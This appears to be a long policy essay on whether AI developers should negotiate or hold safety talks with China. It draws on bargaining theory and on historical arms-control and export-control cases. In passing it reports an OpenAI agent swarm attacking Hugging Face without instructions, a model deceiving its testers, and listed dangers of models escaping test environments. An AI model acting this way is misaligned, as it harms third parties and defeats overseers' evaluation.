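About two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours. They can vote against a president who ignores them, but most have no vote on who runs Anthropic. A government can also send inspectors, impose fines and prosecute. If Zhipu broke a private agreement to slow down, its American partner could complain publicly and stop cooperating, but it would have trouble suing over a deal that might be illegal under competition law.

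Governments can verify less than this suggests. The New Indian Express compares the problem with nuclear testing. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because they couldn't detect those. Amodei has suggested a "speed limit" on AI self-improvement, modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those talks capped missiles, which satellites could count. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

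Fist and colleagues want Washington to speed up work on verification technology because, until it exists, a government's promise to respect a speed limit will be almost as hard to check as a company's.

An agreement between AI companies could in principle give each side's evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory, but only a state could impose a legal penalty for a violation they found. Anthropic has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outside testers who have access similar to an employee's while a model is in development. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service, but China's rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory, according to Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express.

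The accountability argument has other weaknesses. If a government refuses to negotiate, leaving a subject to governments means that nobody negotiates it. A government may also be close to the industry it is supposed to control. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe argues in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the Trump administration has allowed economic power to become political influence. Technology companies can then cite national security to support policies that suit their business. If their preferences already shape the American position, excluding them from negotiations changes less than it seems to. Chinese citizens cannot remove their leaders through a competitive election.

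An elected government that refuses to bargain over the pace of AI has still made a choice, possibly a terrible one. A company that made its own deal with Beijing would be overriding that choice on behalf of people who never elected it. A company that fears disaster can instead slow its own work, publish its evidence and lobby Congress. This argument is much weaker where the government has no policy to override. For example, two developers that ran each other's published tests would hardly be overriding a government's decision.

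### The charge that safety warnings protect profits

American developers have been warning about dangerous AI while facing growing business competition from China. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, usually for less than the price of a subscription to a closed American model. Tom's Hardware cites a September 2026 estimate by Firefox maker Mozilla that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. It also cites a July Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic, normally rivals, were both warning policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models.

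Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the calls for a slowdown "very suspicious". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the related point that a slowdown that preserved the current order would suit Anthropic well. The company is ahead in the race it wants to slow, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and talks of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

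This interest could affect a negotiation even if everyone at the company were sincere. Suppose an American developer with a closed model and a Chinese institute drafted a rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model. The rule has a real safety purpose, because people can strip the safeguards out of a downloaded model. The American developer could comply by switching off access. An open-weight developer couldn't, because it has no control over copies already downloaded. The American developer would have helped write a rule that removed its cheapest competitors from the market. Von Thun warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel".

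Most of these critics don't accuse the companies of inventing the risks. Von Thun thinks that many of the safety views are "very genuinely held", and Loke says the companies have both safety concerns and commercial anxiety. Zhao adds that financial pressure can push either way. A company that must show investors growth has reason to release models faster, while one short of money for computing power may postpone training. Financial pressure alone can't explain the calls for a slowdown.

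Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they are subject to. On this view, companies ask for rules that they can tolerate but their competitors can't. But Stigler's theory can't be used to judge whether a particular warning is true. If an American company says that its model deceived its testers, other researchers can examine the evidence, whatever the company stands to gain.

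A negotiator needs more independence than a witness because negotiators choose between possible terms, and outsiders rarely see the terms they turned down. Even an honest judge is expected to step aside if they own shares in one of the parties. Governments have commercial interests too. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology research at Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast that China has made open-weight models part of its geopolitical position. But a government at least has to consider interests beyond one company's revenue.

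### What developers ask of governments

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement. Its website counted 1,171 employee signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they didn't ask for an immediate pause. They reasoned that people might need more time at some point, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

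The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed about how much governments should do. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, hoped the governance tools would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

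Their employers were cautious. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that OpenAI said AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Altman did not sign, but CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reports that he told journalists in Washington that "we agree on a lot of the principles".

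Amodei went further in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because of two developments. AI was beginning to help build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without instructions to do so. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps, with different people responsible for each.

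| Step | Content | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside testers check a company's safety practices from inside and report incidents | Each developer; Anthropic committed itself at once |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Developers in democratic countries, with government support |
| Global coordination | An attempt at agreement with authoritarian states, with attention to verification | The United States and other democratic governments |

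Amodei leaves dealing with Beijing to governments. The New Indian Express says he describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, with the speed limit on self-improvement third. He wants companies to set standards among themselves while laws are pending, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying this should happen "in parallel with the regulatory route". In his November sequel, he again says the United States should coordinate with China, and he praises the White House for agreeing the incident channel.

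Shultz objects that the founder of a technology company shouldn't make diplomatic recommendations for the United States. That standard would rule out much ordinary lobbying, and publicly advising one's own government is very different from negotiating with another. Shultz's stronger complaint is that Amodei's advice increases tension with the country Washington most needs to work with on AI safety.

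### The replies from Beijing and Washington

On Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay, a Reuters journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the calls for a slowdown and about his claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman replied that threat narratives, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. State media were harsher. China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". According to The Insider, a Global Times column described it as part of a Cold War playbook and accused American companies of trying to slow China's industry and exclude the country from writing the rules.

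Zhao thinks the ministry was responding to Amodei's framing, not taking a position on any particular way of pacing AI. China's technical committee on cybersecurity standards has published a safety framework that lists several of the dangers Amodei worries about, including models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. Schaefer likewise thinks China takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

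Trump rejected the idea within three days of the essay. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and later said "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express. His administration also argued that the United States couldn't risk slowing down because China wasn't. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes Trump and Xi as holding the two keys to the plan. Neither was willing to use his, although the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the plan. Broad agreement among American developers therefore had little immediate effect on either government's policy.

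The two governments nevertheless agreed later that month to hold an AI dialogue and set up the incident channel. Both measures were much smaller than a slowdown, so they don't prove that Beijing would accept a proposal from an official that it rejects from a company. But Bessent had also talked about China in alarming terms, saying that if it took the lead in AI "nothing else would matter", and Chinese officials still met him, presumably because he could speak for Washington and had tariffs to discuss.

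A company lacks a government's authority, so its listeners have more reason to look for a commercial motive. Amodei gave them one in his essay by asking for a slowdown together with chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and better protection against model theft, all of which would help keep American companies ahead. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that nobody should expect China to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". He suggests talking about what both sides stand to lose.

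Some of the hostility was specific to Anthropic. It had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, citing national security, and Yuyuan Tantian had accused it of bad behaviour two weeks before the essay appeared. A developer with a different history might be received better, so the episode is limited evidence about companies in general. But it does suggest that a developer lobbying for restrictions on China is badly placed to propose terms to Beijing.

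### Making deals and holding conversations

People who want governments to handle negotiation can mean either that only governments should make binding deals with a rival state or that companies shouldn't talk to the rival's experts at all. The second claim is much broader, and most of the argument for the first doesn't support it.

A company's inability to bind its competitors is a problem when it promises a slowdown, but not when an engineer is explaining how a model evaded a test. A company also doesn't need chips or tariff relief to offer if it isn't asking for anything. It can keep a safety promise that doesn't depend on the other side, and the public can hold its own government responsible for any later treaty, regardless of who discussed the technical problems first.

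Of the four premises, only conflict of interest matters much in ordinary conversation. A developer chooses which dangers to emphasise, and might say a lot about open-weight models but little about its own incidents. Chinese participants have similar incentives. The organisers can reduce the problem by inviting academics with no stake in either company and publishing a general account of the discussion. Officials who receive a briefing should hear about the company's commercial interest along with its technical opinion.

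Opposing a bargain is consistent with favouring more conversation. The Korea Times column rejects a package deal with China but calls for many more Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks, so that each side can see what the other fears and how it is responding. Anyone arguing that companies should stay silent would need evidence that the conversations themselves do harm, for example by revealing what the United States would accept or by weakening its allies.

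## How company talks can reveal a negotiating position

A government that bargains with a rival tries to hide the worst terms it would still accept, which bargaining theorists call its reservation point. If the rival learns those terms, it can offer exactly that and wait. Company talks could reveal them even if nobody at the meeting bargains or means any harm, though the danger depends a lot on what the company's staff know.

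### Six visits or fourteen

Suppose two states are negotiating over inspections of data centres. The inspecting state wants as many inspections as it can get but would settle for 6 a year. The host state wants as few as possible but would accept up to 14. Both would prefer any number from 6 to 14 over no deal, and neither knows the other's limit.

In ordinary haggling, each side opens with a demand it doesn't expect to get and then gives way. If the inspecting state opens at 18 visits and the host at 2, and they concede at the same pace, they meet at 10. That is 4 more than the inspecting state needed and 4 fewer than the host could bear. But a side in a hurry tends to concede faster, and one with a good outside option (what it gets if there is no deal) can hold out longer. If the two sides are otherwise alike, a result near the middle is a reasonable guess.

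Now an engineer from the inspecting state tells a visiting professor that officials would be content with 6 visits. If the professor passes this on and the host believes it, the host can offer 6, or perhaps 7, and refuse to move. The two states still reach a deal, but the inspecting state loses most of what it would have gained. With fewer visits, it is also more likely to miss a violation.

Even a vague hint can hurt the side that gives it. Suppose the host makes a single final offer and thinks the other side's minimum is equally likely to be any whole number from 5 to 12. An offer of *x* visits saves the host 14 − *x* visits compared with its limit of 14, and the other side accepts with probability (*x* − 4)/8. The host's expected saving is the saving times the probability, which is largest when it offers 9 visits. The best offer falls as the host learns more.

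| What the host knows about the other side's minimum | Best final offer | Visits above the true minimum of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| It is between 5 and 12 | 9 | 3 |
| It is between 5 and 8 | 8 | 2 |
| It is between 5 and 7 | 7 | 1 |
| It is exactly 6 | 6 | 0 |

An engineer who says only that "eight would be plenty" has therefore cost the country one visit a year.

In this example, secrecy can also prevent a deal that both states want. A host that knows only the widest range offers 9, so the talks fail if the true minimum is 10, 11 or 12. This happens in three cases out of eight, even though the host would have accepted 14.

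### Tokyo's fallback

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the United States learned Japan's reservation point, the least favorable terms it would accept. The US Naval Institute recounts that Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by proposing that the naval powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap some existing ones and fix a ratio between their fleets. He wanted Japan to have 6 tons for every 10 American tons, but Japan wanted 7.

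A codebreaking office led by Herbert Yardley was reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. According to the US Army, which paid for the office jointly with the State Department, Yardley's team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. Tokyo sent the most important one on 28 November. In the version Yardley published in his 1931 memoir, *The American Black Chamber*, Tokyo told its delegates to try for 10 to 6.5 if they couldn't get 10 to 7. As a last resort, they could accept 10 to 6 in return for a limit on fortifications in the Pacific.

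Hughes held out for 10 to 6, the lowest ratio Japan would accept, and Japan agreed to it in December. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands, which was the condition the telegram had attached to that ratio.

The treaty eventually allowed the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000. At a ratio of 10 to 7, Japan would have had 367,500 tons. The difference of 52,500 tons equals one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted, and would have made Japan's battle fleet a sixth bigger. *United States Cryptologic History*, a volume in the National Security Agency's historical series, says naval personnel on both sides thought the difference could affect, or even decide, whether Japan could fend off the American fleet in a war.

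Historians disagree about how much the codebreaking mattered. The NSA credits Yardley's office with letting the United States "out-negotiate" Japan. According to Nedved (2023) in *Impact of Yardley*, the office learned around this time that Japan would also give way over Yap, a Pacific island where undersea cables met. But *United States Cryptologic History* suggests that the two countries might have reached the same ratio anyway. Britain and the United States both demanded it and had strong bargaining positions, and The New York Times had guessed Japan's limit without reading any telegrams. Munson notes that the American negotiators also had reports from the embassy in Tokyo, including more than a thousand pages of telegrams a month from its intelligence staff.

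The decrypts probably helped Hughes more by giving him confidence than by securing the ratio. Without them, he would have had to worry that Japan might walk out if he refused to compromise. Their effect is hard to measure more precisely because decision-makers often leave no record of how they used intelligence.

Japan also did fairly well out of the treaty. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that mutual limits would shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan. *United States Cryptologic History* judges that Japan did better in naval matters than either of the larger powers. Japan would have fallen further behind in an unrestricted building race, and the Americans later didn't build all the ships they were allowed. A state that ends up at its reservation point can still be much better off than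 it would be without a deal.

At the next two naval conferences, British codebreakers had the advantage. In 1927 they were reading the main American and Japanese codes, but the talks in Geneva still collapsed because Britain wanted more cruisers than Congress would pay to match. Knowing the other side's limit doesn't help if the two sides' limits don't overlap. In London in 1930 they read every delegation's messages, but Britain's best source was personal contact with the delegates, and codebreaking was a strong second. Munson writes that American naval attachés in Tokyo had earlier got useful information from acquaintances "out of friendship or after consuming too much alcohol". This matters for companies because a safety dialogue provides the same kind of personal contact.

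At the 1930 conference, Japanese diplomats reported that some British naval officers were unofficially encouraging the Japanese navy's delegates to take a position that might have wrecked the talks. The officers had their own views about how many ships Britain needed. A developer's staff may likewise disagree with their government about AI, and a rival's delegation would be interested in that disagreement.

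### How the information gets out

A company could most directly reveal its government's negotiating position by repeating what officials have said. Developers talk to their governments often enough that this could happen. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of a congressional committee in separate classified sessions. Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026) reports that the discussions touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. Later that year, Sam Altman saw the government's proposed framework for evaluating advanced models before its deadline, according to a CNBC report cited in Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. That framework was domestic, but an executive who sees drafts of domestic policy could plausibly also see a draft position for talks with China, particularly if officials want to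 know whether it would work.

People can also reveal a position without stating it. Maxwell reported that American researchers asked Concordia AI about a mutual slowdown. A listener could have taken the question as a sign that Washington was interested, although nothing suggests that an official prompted it.

Answers to hypothetical questions are riskier. During the Cold War arms talks, the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin said he was "thinking out loud" and described three ways of dealing with submarine missiles. The two sides could leave them unlimited, limit the number of submarines, or limit the total number of missiles and let each side choose how many to put at sea. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, reported these options in *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Dobrynin hadn't committed Moscow to anything, but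 he could learn a lot from which option interested the Americans. A Chinese expert could similarly ask an American engineer to compare three inspection schemes. If the engineer replies that the second "would catch most cheating", that answer helps the expert work out the least that the American side needs.

Remarks about capabilities and security can affect the bargain less directly. Suppose an American developer admits that its latest training run failed, or that it couldn't tell whether someone had copied its model. Beijing might infer from the first admission that the American lead is smaller than officials claim, and from the second that the lead may not last. In either case, it might conclude that Washington needs a deal more than it says, and offer less.

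Documents can reveal more than the person sharing them intends. Before the 1930 conference, the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, gave American officials exact copies of British diplomatic telegrams. *United States Cryptologic History* explains that codebreakers could have compared them with the coded versions to reconstruct Britain's codebooks. MacDonald was lucky that the Americans had closed Yardley's codebreaking office several months earlier. A developer takes a similar risk if it shares the full log of a safety incident. A foreign researcher might learn from the log how the model misbehaved, but also how the company monitors its systems and what the monitoring misses.

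Finally, someone can spy on the company. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that while working for Google he took more than two thousand pages describing its specialised AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Evidence at trial showed he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

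Ding copied the files from Google's network, so a ban on safety talks would not have stopped him. The files also concerned hardware, not the treaty terms the US government would accept. They could still matter in a negotiation, because a country that learns to build better computing infrastructure has less need to trade for access to foreign chips.

In a more recent case, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026, and prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Mint. Mint reports no claim that he was working for a foreign government. If the allegation is true, the location is worrying because executives are among the few people at a company likely to discuss what officials have told them privately.

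Safety talks can make spying easier by bringing outsiders into a company's offices or taking staff and their laptops abroad. The company can reduce this risk by meeting in a hired room with clean devices. It can't do much at a meeting to protect secrets that a spy already has, so the talks should be judged by how much more a rival could learn from them than it could learn anyway.

### Kissinger's channel and Smith's

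Even officials of one government can undercut each other if they use two channels. The United States and the Soviet Union began formal Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969, with Gerard Smith leading the American delegation. Nixon and Kissinger distrusted their own officials and wanted credit for any agreement, so Kissinger also negotiated privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, without telling Smith or the secretaries of state and defense.

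*Nixon and Arms Control*, by Garrity and Mahan, describes a package that Kissinger offered Dobrynin on 9 January 1971. The United States would accept a treaty limiting missile defences if the Soviet Union started no new land-based intercontinental missiles while the two sides negotiated limits on offensive weapons. Moscow wanted to settle missile defences first and offensive weapons later.

Kissinger had seen the danger of using two channels. In a conversation in the White House Map Room, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he asked Dobrynin to make sure Soviet diplomats didn't discuss their talks with other Americans. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, he also told Dobrynin what to say to the American secretary of state and what to leave out, which meant trusting the rival to keep secrets from Kissinger's own colleagues.

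It didn't work very well. By March 1971 Kissinger was complaining to Nixon that the Soviets were "feeling out whether Smith is willing to give more". In May, at a dinner and then during a five-hour conversation on a boat, Semenov outlined something very close to Kissinger's secret offer. Smith thought it was a new Soviet proposal and wanted to answer it.

The transcript in the State Department's *Editorial Note* shows Kissinger's problem when he rang Dobrynin on 11 May. He couldn't tell Smith that the offer had come from the White House, but if he did nothing, Smith would formally reply to a proposal that Nixon believed he had made himself and that Moscow had yet to answer. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to propose anything and that it was "just a delegation fishing".

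It is unclear how much Semenov knew about the private talks. Dobrynin said the Soviet delegation knew nothing about them. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith* that the Kremlin kept Semenov informed and that Semenov then sought a better deal from Smith. Dobrynin had an obvious reason to deny this. But even if he was telling the truth, the two channels caused trouble, because Kissinger couldn't tell a manoeuvre from a misunderstanding.

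Kissinger's talks with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, also left some Americans knowing less than the people they were negotiating with. In March 1972 the secretary of state, William Rogers, told Dobrynin that the United States wanted submarine missiles in the agreement but that he didn't know the details. Kissinger had already told Dobrynin those details.

The two governments announced their compromise on 20 May 1971, and about a year later they signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an agreement freezing some offensive weapons for five years. Krepon calls the process a "train wreck" that still produced historic agreements. He argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012) that the secrecy didn't improve the terms and contributed to a backlash in the United States. His claim about the terms can't be tested, because it rests on a judgement about what Smith could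 have achieved through a single channel. Nixon and Kissinger thought Smith and his colleagues would have conceded too much.

Unlike Kissinger, a developer has no presidential authority and can't offer to freeze missiles, but talks with one can give the other side a similar opportunity. A Chinese official who can't get an answer from an American negotiator might have an academic put the same question to an American company. If the answers differ, Beijing can use the more generous one, and the negotiator may not know that the company answered.

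### When it helps to tell the rival something

Talks also provide information, which is why the former officials cited by Chow want governments to keep holding them. Companies could learn things that officials would miss. For example, an engineer who hears how a Chinese laboratory tests its models can judge whether the tests are any good.

This information could improve a government's negotiating position. Krepon notes that American officials drew up their options for SALT before the intelligence agencies fully understood the scale of the Soviet missile build-up. Chinese companies may have turned away the advisers to the US Congress partly to keep such information from them, although Razdan notes that Washington was then accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models.

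There is also a case for letting the rival learn something. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight at all, since war is costly and there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost each side 10. That state can expect 50 from fighting (60 minus 10) and its opponent 30 (40 minus 10). Both therefore do better by settling if the stronger state gets between 50 and 70.

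But suppose the stronger state wrongly believes it has a 90 per cent chance of winning. It expects 80 from a war and rejects anything less, while its opponent won't offer more than 70. They fight because of a mistake that accurate information would have corrected. Fearon argues that states can't simply exchange this information because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither believes what the other says.

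The same thing could happen in an AI race. If Beijing wrongly believed that an American company was a few months from a decisive military advantage, it would have a strong reason to cut corners to catch up. Evidence that the system didn't exist, or didn't work, might reduce that pressure. A company's word alone wouldn't be very convincing, since developers like to impress investors and also have reasons to play down dangers. A result that Chinese researchers could reproduce would be more convincing, as would an embarrassing failure, because companies rarely invent those.

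Disclosure doesn't always calm a rival. If the American company really were a few months from such an advantage, proof of it would give Beijing more reason to race. Fearon also describes conflicts caused by a lack of trust in future promises. Two governments could agree on who was ahead and still reject a limit on AI development because neither could be sure the other would keep to it. Better information about today's models wouldn't solve that problem, though better verification might.

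Revealing a limit can even strengthen a bargainer. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to concede. The inspecting state in the earlier example could pass a law forbidding any treaty with fewer than 9 visits. The host, which can tolerate 14, would then have to accept at least 9 or go without a treaty. Such a law could also undo much of the harm from a leak of the figure of 6. But it would block a deal if the host's real limit turned out to be 8.

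The commitment works only if the host believes it, and companies can affect that. A developer that publishes sound evidence that inspectors need 9 visits to catch a hidden training run makes the government's position more convincing. But if its engineers privately tell Chinese colleagues that 6 visits would be enough, the host may expect the law to change and decide to wait.

### What a company has to know first

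A company can reveal only what it knows or what a listener can work out from its remarks. The developers who went to Geneva in July 2023, before official AI talks began, had no American negotiating position to leak. Most engineers today are in a similar situation. They may know a lot about models, but no official has told them how many inspections the president would accept.

The risk is greater for the small group of people who advise officials. Someone who helped the US government draft a definition of an AI incident might know that the government would prefer a warning within 24 hours but would accept one within 72. That person shouldn't discuss deadlines with a Chinese institute. Rules on who receives official briefings can keep the group small, but technical staff can still estimate a secret figure themselves. If a developer's security team calculates how often inspectors must visit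 to detect cheating, it may have found the minimum its government would accept without being told.

A government's timing can be sensitive even when its terms aren't. Nixon and Kissinger wanted agreements before the 1972 election, and Krepon considers it a basic rule of diplomacy not to negotiate against a deadline. A lobbyist who mentions that the White House badly wants something to sign at the next summit tells the other side it can gain by waiting.

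A lot of useful safety information carries little of this risk. A developer can explain a published test, describe a flaw it has already fixed, suggest wording for a glossary, or repeat a public promise. None of these reveals what Washington would concede to Beijing. Separately, the company still has to consider export controls and whether the material would help someone build a weapon.

The doubtful cases are mostly questions that mix technical facts with the terms of an agreement. "How would you detect a hidden training run?" is a technical question if the answer comes from a published paper. "How many visits would you need?" may also sound technical, but the company should leave it to the negotiators while the two governments are discussing inspections.

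## What company talks do to allies' bargaining power

A company can weaken its government's allies without revealing anyone's reservation point, just by giving the rival something the rival would otherwise have needed an ally or a deal to get.

### Eighteen points

In a simple example, three governments are discussing inspections of AI data centres. The home state, where the leading developers are, and its rival would each open their data centres, and an ally of the home state would send testers whom both trust. The deal is worth 18 points in total. It falls through if any of the three leaves, so they split the points equally and get 6 each.

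A developer in the home state then offers its own testers, and the rival accepts them. The home state and the rival no longer need the ally, so they take 9 points each and the ally gets nothing.

Now the developer also runs workshops where its engineers teach the rival's laboratories to find dangerous flaws in their models. This training was part of what the rival wanted from the deal, and it is worth 4 points to the rival even if there is no deal. The two governments bargain over the remaining 14 points and split them evenly, so the rival ends up with 11 (4 plus 7) and the home state with 7.

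| Situation | Home state | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are indispensable | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The company can replace the ally | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| The company also gives the rival 4 without a deal | 7 | 0 | 11 |

The home state ends up one point better off, so its government might not object if it looked only at its own share. The ally bears the whole loss. But if the developer runs the workshops and nobody can replace the ally's testers, the home state and the ally both lose, ending up with 4⅔ points each while the rival gets 8⅔.

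The three-way splits use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Each party receives the value its arrival at the table adds, averaged over every possible order of arrival. If all three are indispensable, the last to arrive adds the full 18. Each party comes last in two of the six orders, so each averages 6. Once the company can replace the ally, the ally's arrival adds nothing in any order.

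The split of 11 and 7 follows John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution. Each side gets its outside option plus half of the remaining gains, if the two are equally matched and can divide the gains freely.

Real talks differ from the example in several ways that change the numbers:

- A company can rarely replace an ally completely. If the deal is worth 12 without the ally and 18 with it, the ally still gets 2 points and the others 8 each.
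- The example treats the company as an arm of its government. A company that demanded its own share would be competing with the ally to supply testers, and each would get 1½ points, with 7½ for each of the other two.
- The rival's 4 points come out of the 18. If the workshops produced a benefit on top of the deal, the total would be 22, and the home state would still get 9.
- A fallback may not matter if using it means walking out. In a 1989 experiment by the economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, a fallback mainly affected the split when it was worth more than an equal share. A rival with 9 points on offer has little reason to leave for 4. Workshops that carry on during the negotiations are a stronger lever, because the rival benefits while it waits.

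Governments also deal with each other on many subjects at once. An ally that gets nothing from an inspection deal can retaliate over trade or military bases, and the home state has to take that into account.

### Turbines for Siberian gas

In 1982 the United States tried to stop its European allies from helping to build a gas pipeline from Siberia. West German, French and Italian companies were buying the gas, and European manufacturers were supplying much of the equipment. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Ronald Reagan barred American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The following June he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms using American licences.

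Washington had leverage because the turbines that would pump the gas used rotors designed by General Electric, and most of the European turbine makers bought their rotors from the United States. But General Electric had licensed a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, to make them. This ordinary commercial licence to a firm in a friendly country gave the Soviet Union another possible supplier and reduced Washington's leverage.

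European governments, not companies, led the resistance to the ban. Dresser Industries, of Dallas, told its French subsidiary to comply, but the French government then ordered the subsidiary to deliver its compressors anyway. Britain directed four companies to ignore the American rule, although Margaret Thatcher was Reagan's closest ally in Europe. The United States penalised firms that delivered, so they were punished for a dispute between governments. Europeans also complained that American farmers were still selling grain to the Soviet Union.

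Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982 and announced that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc. France said it was not a party to the agreement. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline, and gas began flowing west in 1984.

The effort failed mainly because the allies had never formed a common front. Washington made the rule alone and tried to impose it on companies in countries whose governments disagreed. The United States could delay the pipeline by itself but couldn't stop it, which also shows how hard allies are to replace when they control something physical.

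### Propellers in Leningrad

The Toshiba–Kongsberg case is closer to what people fear from companies. The United States, its main European allies and Japan used an informal body called CoCom to keep a common list of goods that they would not sell to communist countries without each other's consent. Each government enforced the list on its own companies.

Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, shipped large computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the controls. The machines could shape quieter submarine propellers, and the Western allies' export controls, known as CoCom, banned their sale to the Soviet Union. The companies evaded the ban by describing the machines as simpler models on the paperwork. The first four brought in about $17 million.

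In December 1985, an employee of a Japanese trading company that had worked on the deal reported it to CoCom. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The sale became public only in 1987, after American pressure and a Norwegian investigation. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and some members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. Congress later barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years. Japan and Norway tightened their export laws.

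The military damage is disputed. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, but some had become quieter before the machines arrived. The Soviet Union had also learned from Americans spying for it how easily the US Navy was tracking its submarines.

Any CoCom member could supply the Soviet Union with something the others had agreed to withhold, so one careless member could undo the work of the rest. Here two companies gave Moscow part of what it might otherwise have had to bargain for, like the 4 points in the example. The sellers kept the profit from sales that harmed every navy that tracked Soviet submarines. A Norwegian police inquiry found that companies in several other allied countries had also sold the Soviet Union restricted machine tools.

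Unlike the pipeline ban, this rule had the allies' consent, and the Japanese and Norwegian governments punished their own companies for breaking it. The sales also depended on false documents. A developer that tells its own government about a meeting in advance, and exchanges only views there, is doing something very different from what Toshiba Machine did. The comparison fits best if a company secretly hands over a technique that several allied governments have agreed to protect.

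### The June order

Computing power gives American allies little leverage over AI. A UN scientific panel, whose findings Brookings summarises, estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. That leaves roughly 10% for everyone else.

The allies have more leverage through the supply chain. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* credits Japan and South Korea with expertise in making chips, Australia with critical minerals, Israel and Britain with chip design, and India with engineering talent. A developer can't give a Chinese institute a Korean chip factory, so safety talks hardly affect this leverage.

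Britain's well-funded AI Security Institute might expect a role in any agreement that needed trusted testers. But AI developers have much of the same expertise as government testers, and if a Chinese institute could get comparable help from OpenAI or Anthropic, Britain would have less to offer.

So far, however, Washington has done the most damage to allies' position. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June the company received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, it had to disable both models for every customer. The letter cited national security without giving details. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department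 had sent the letter.

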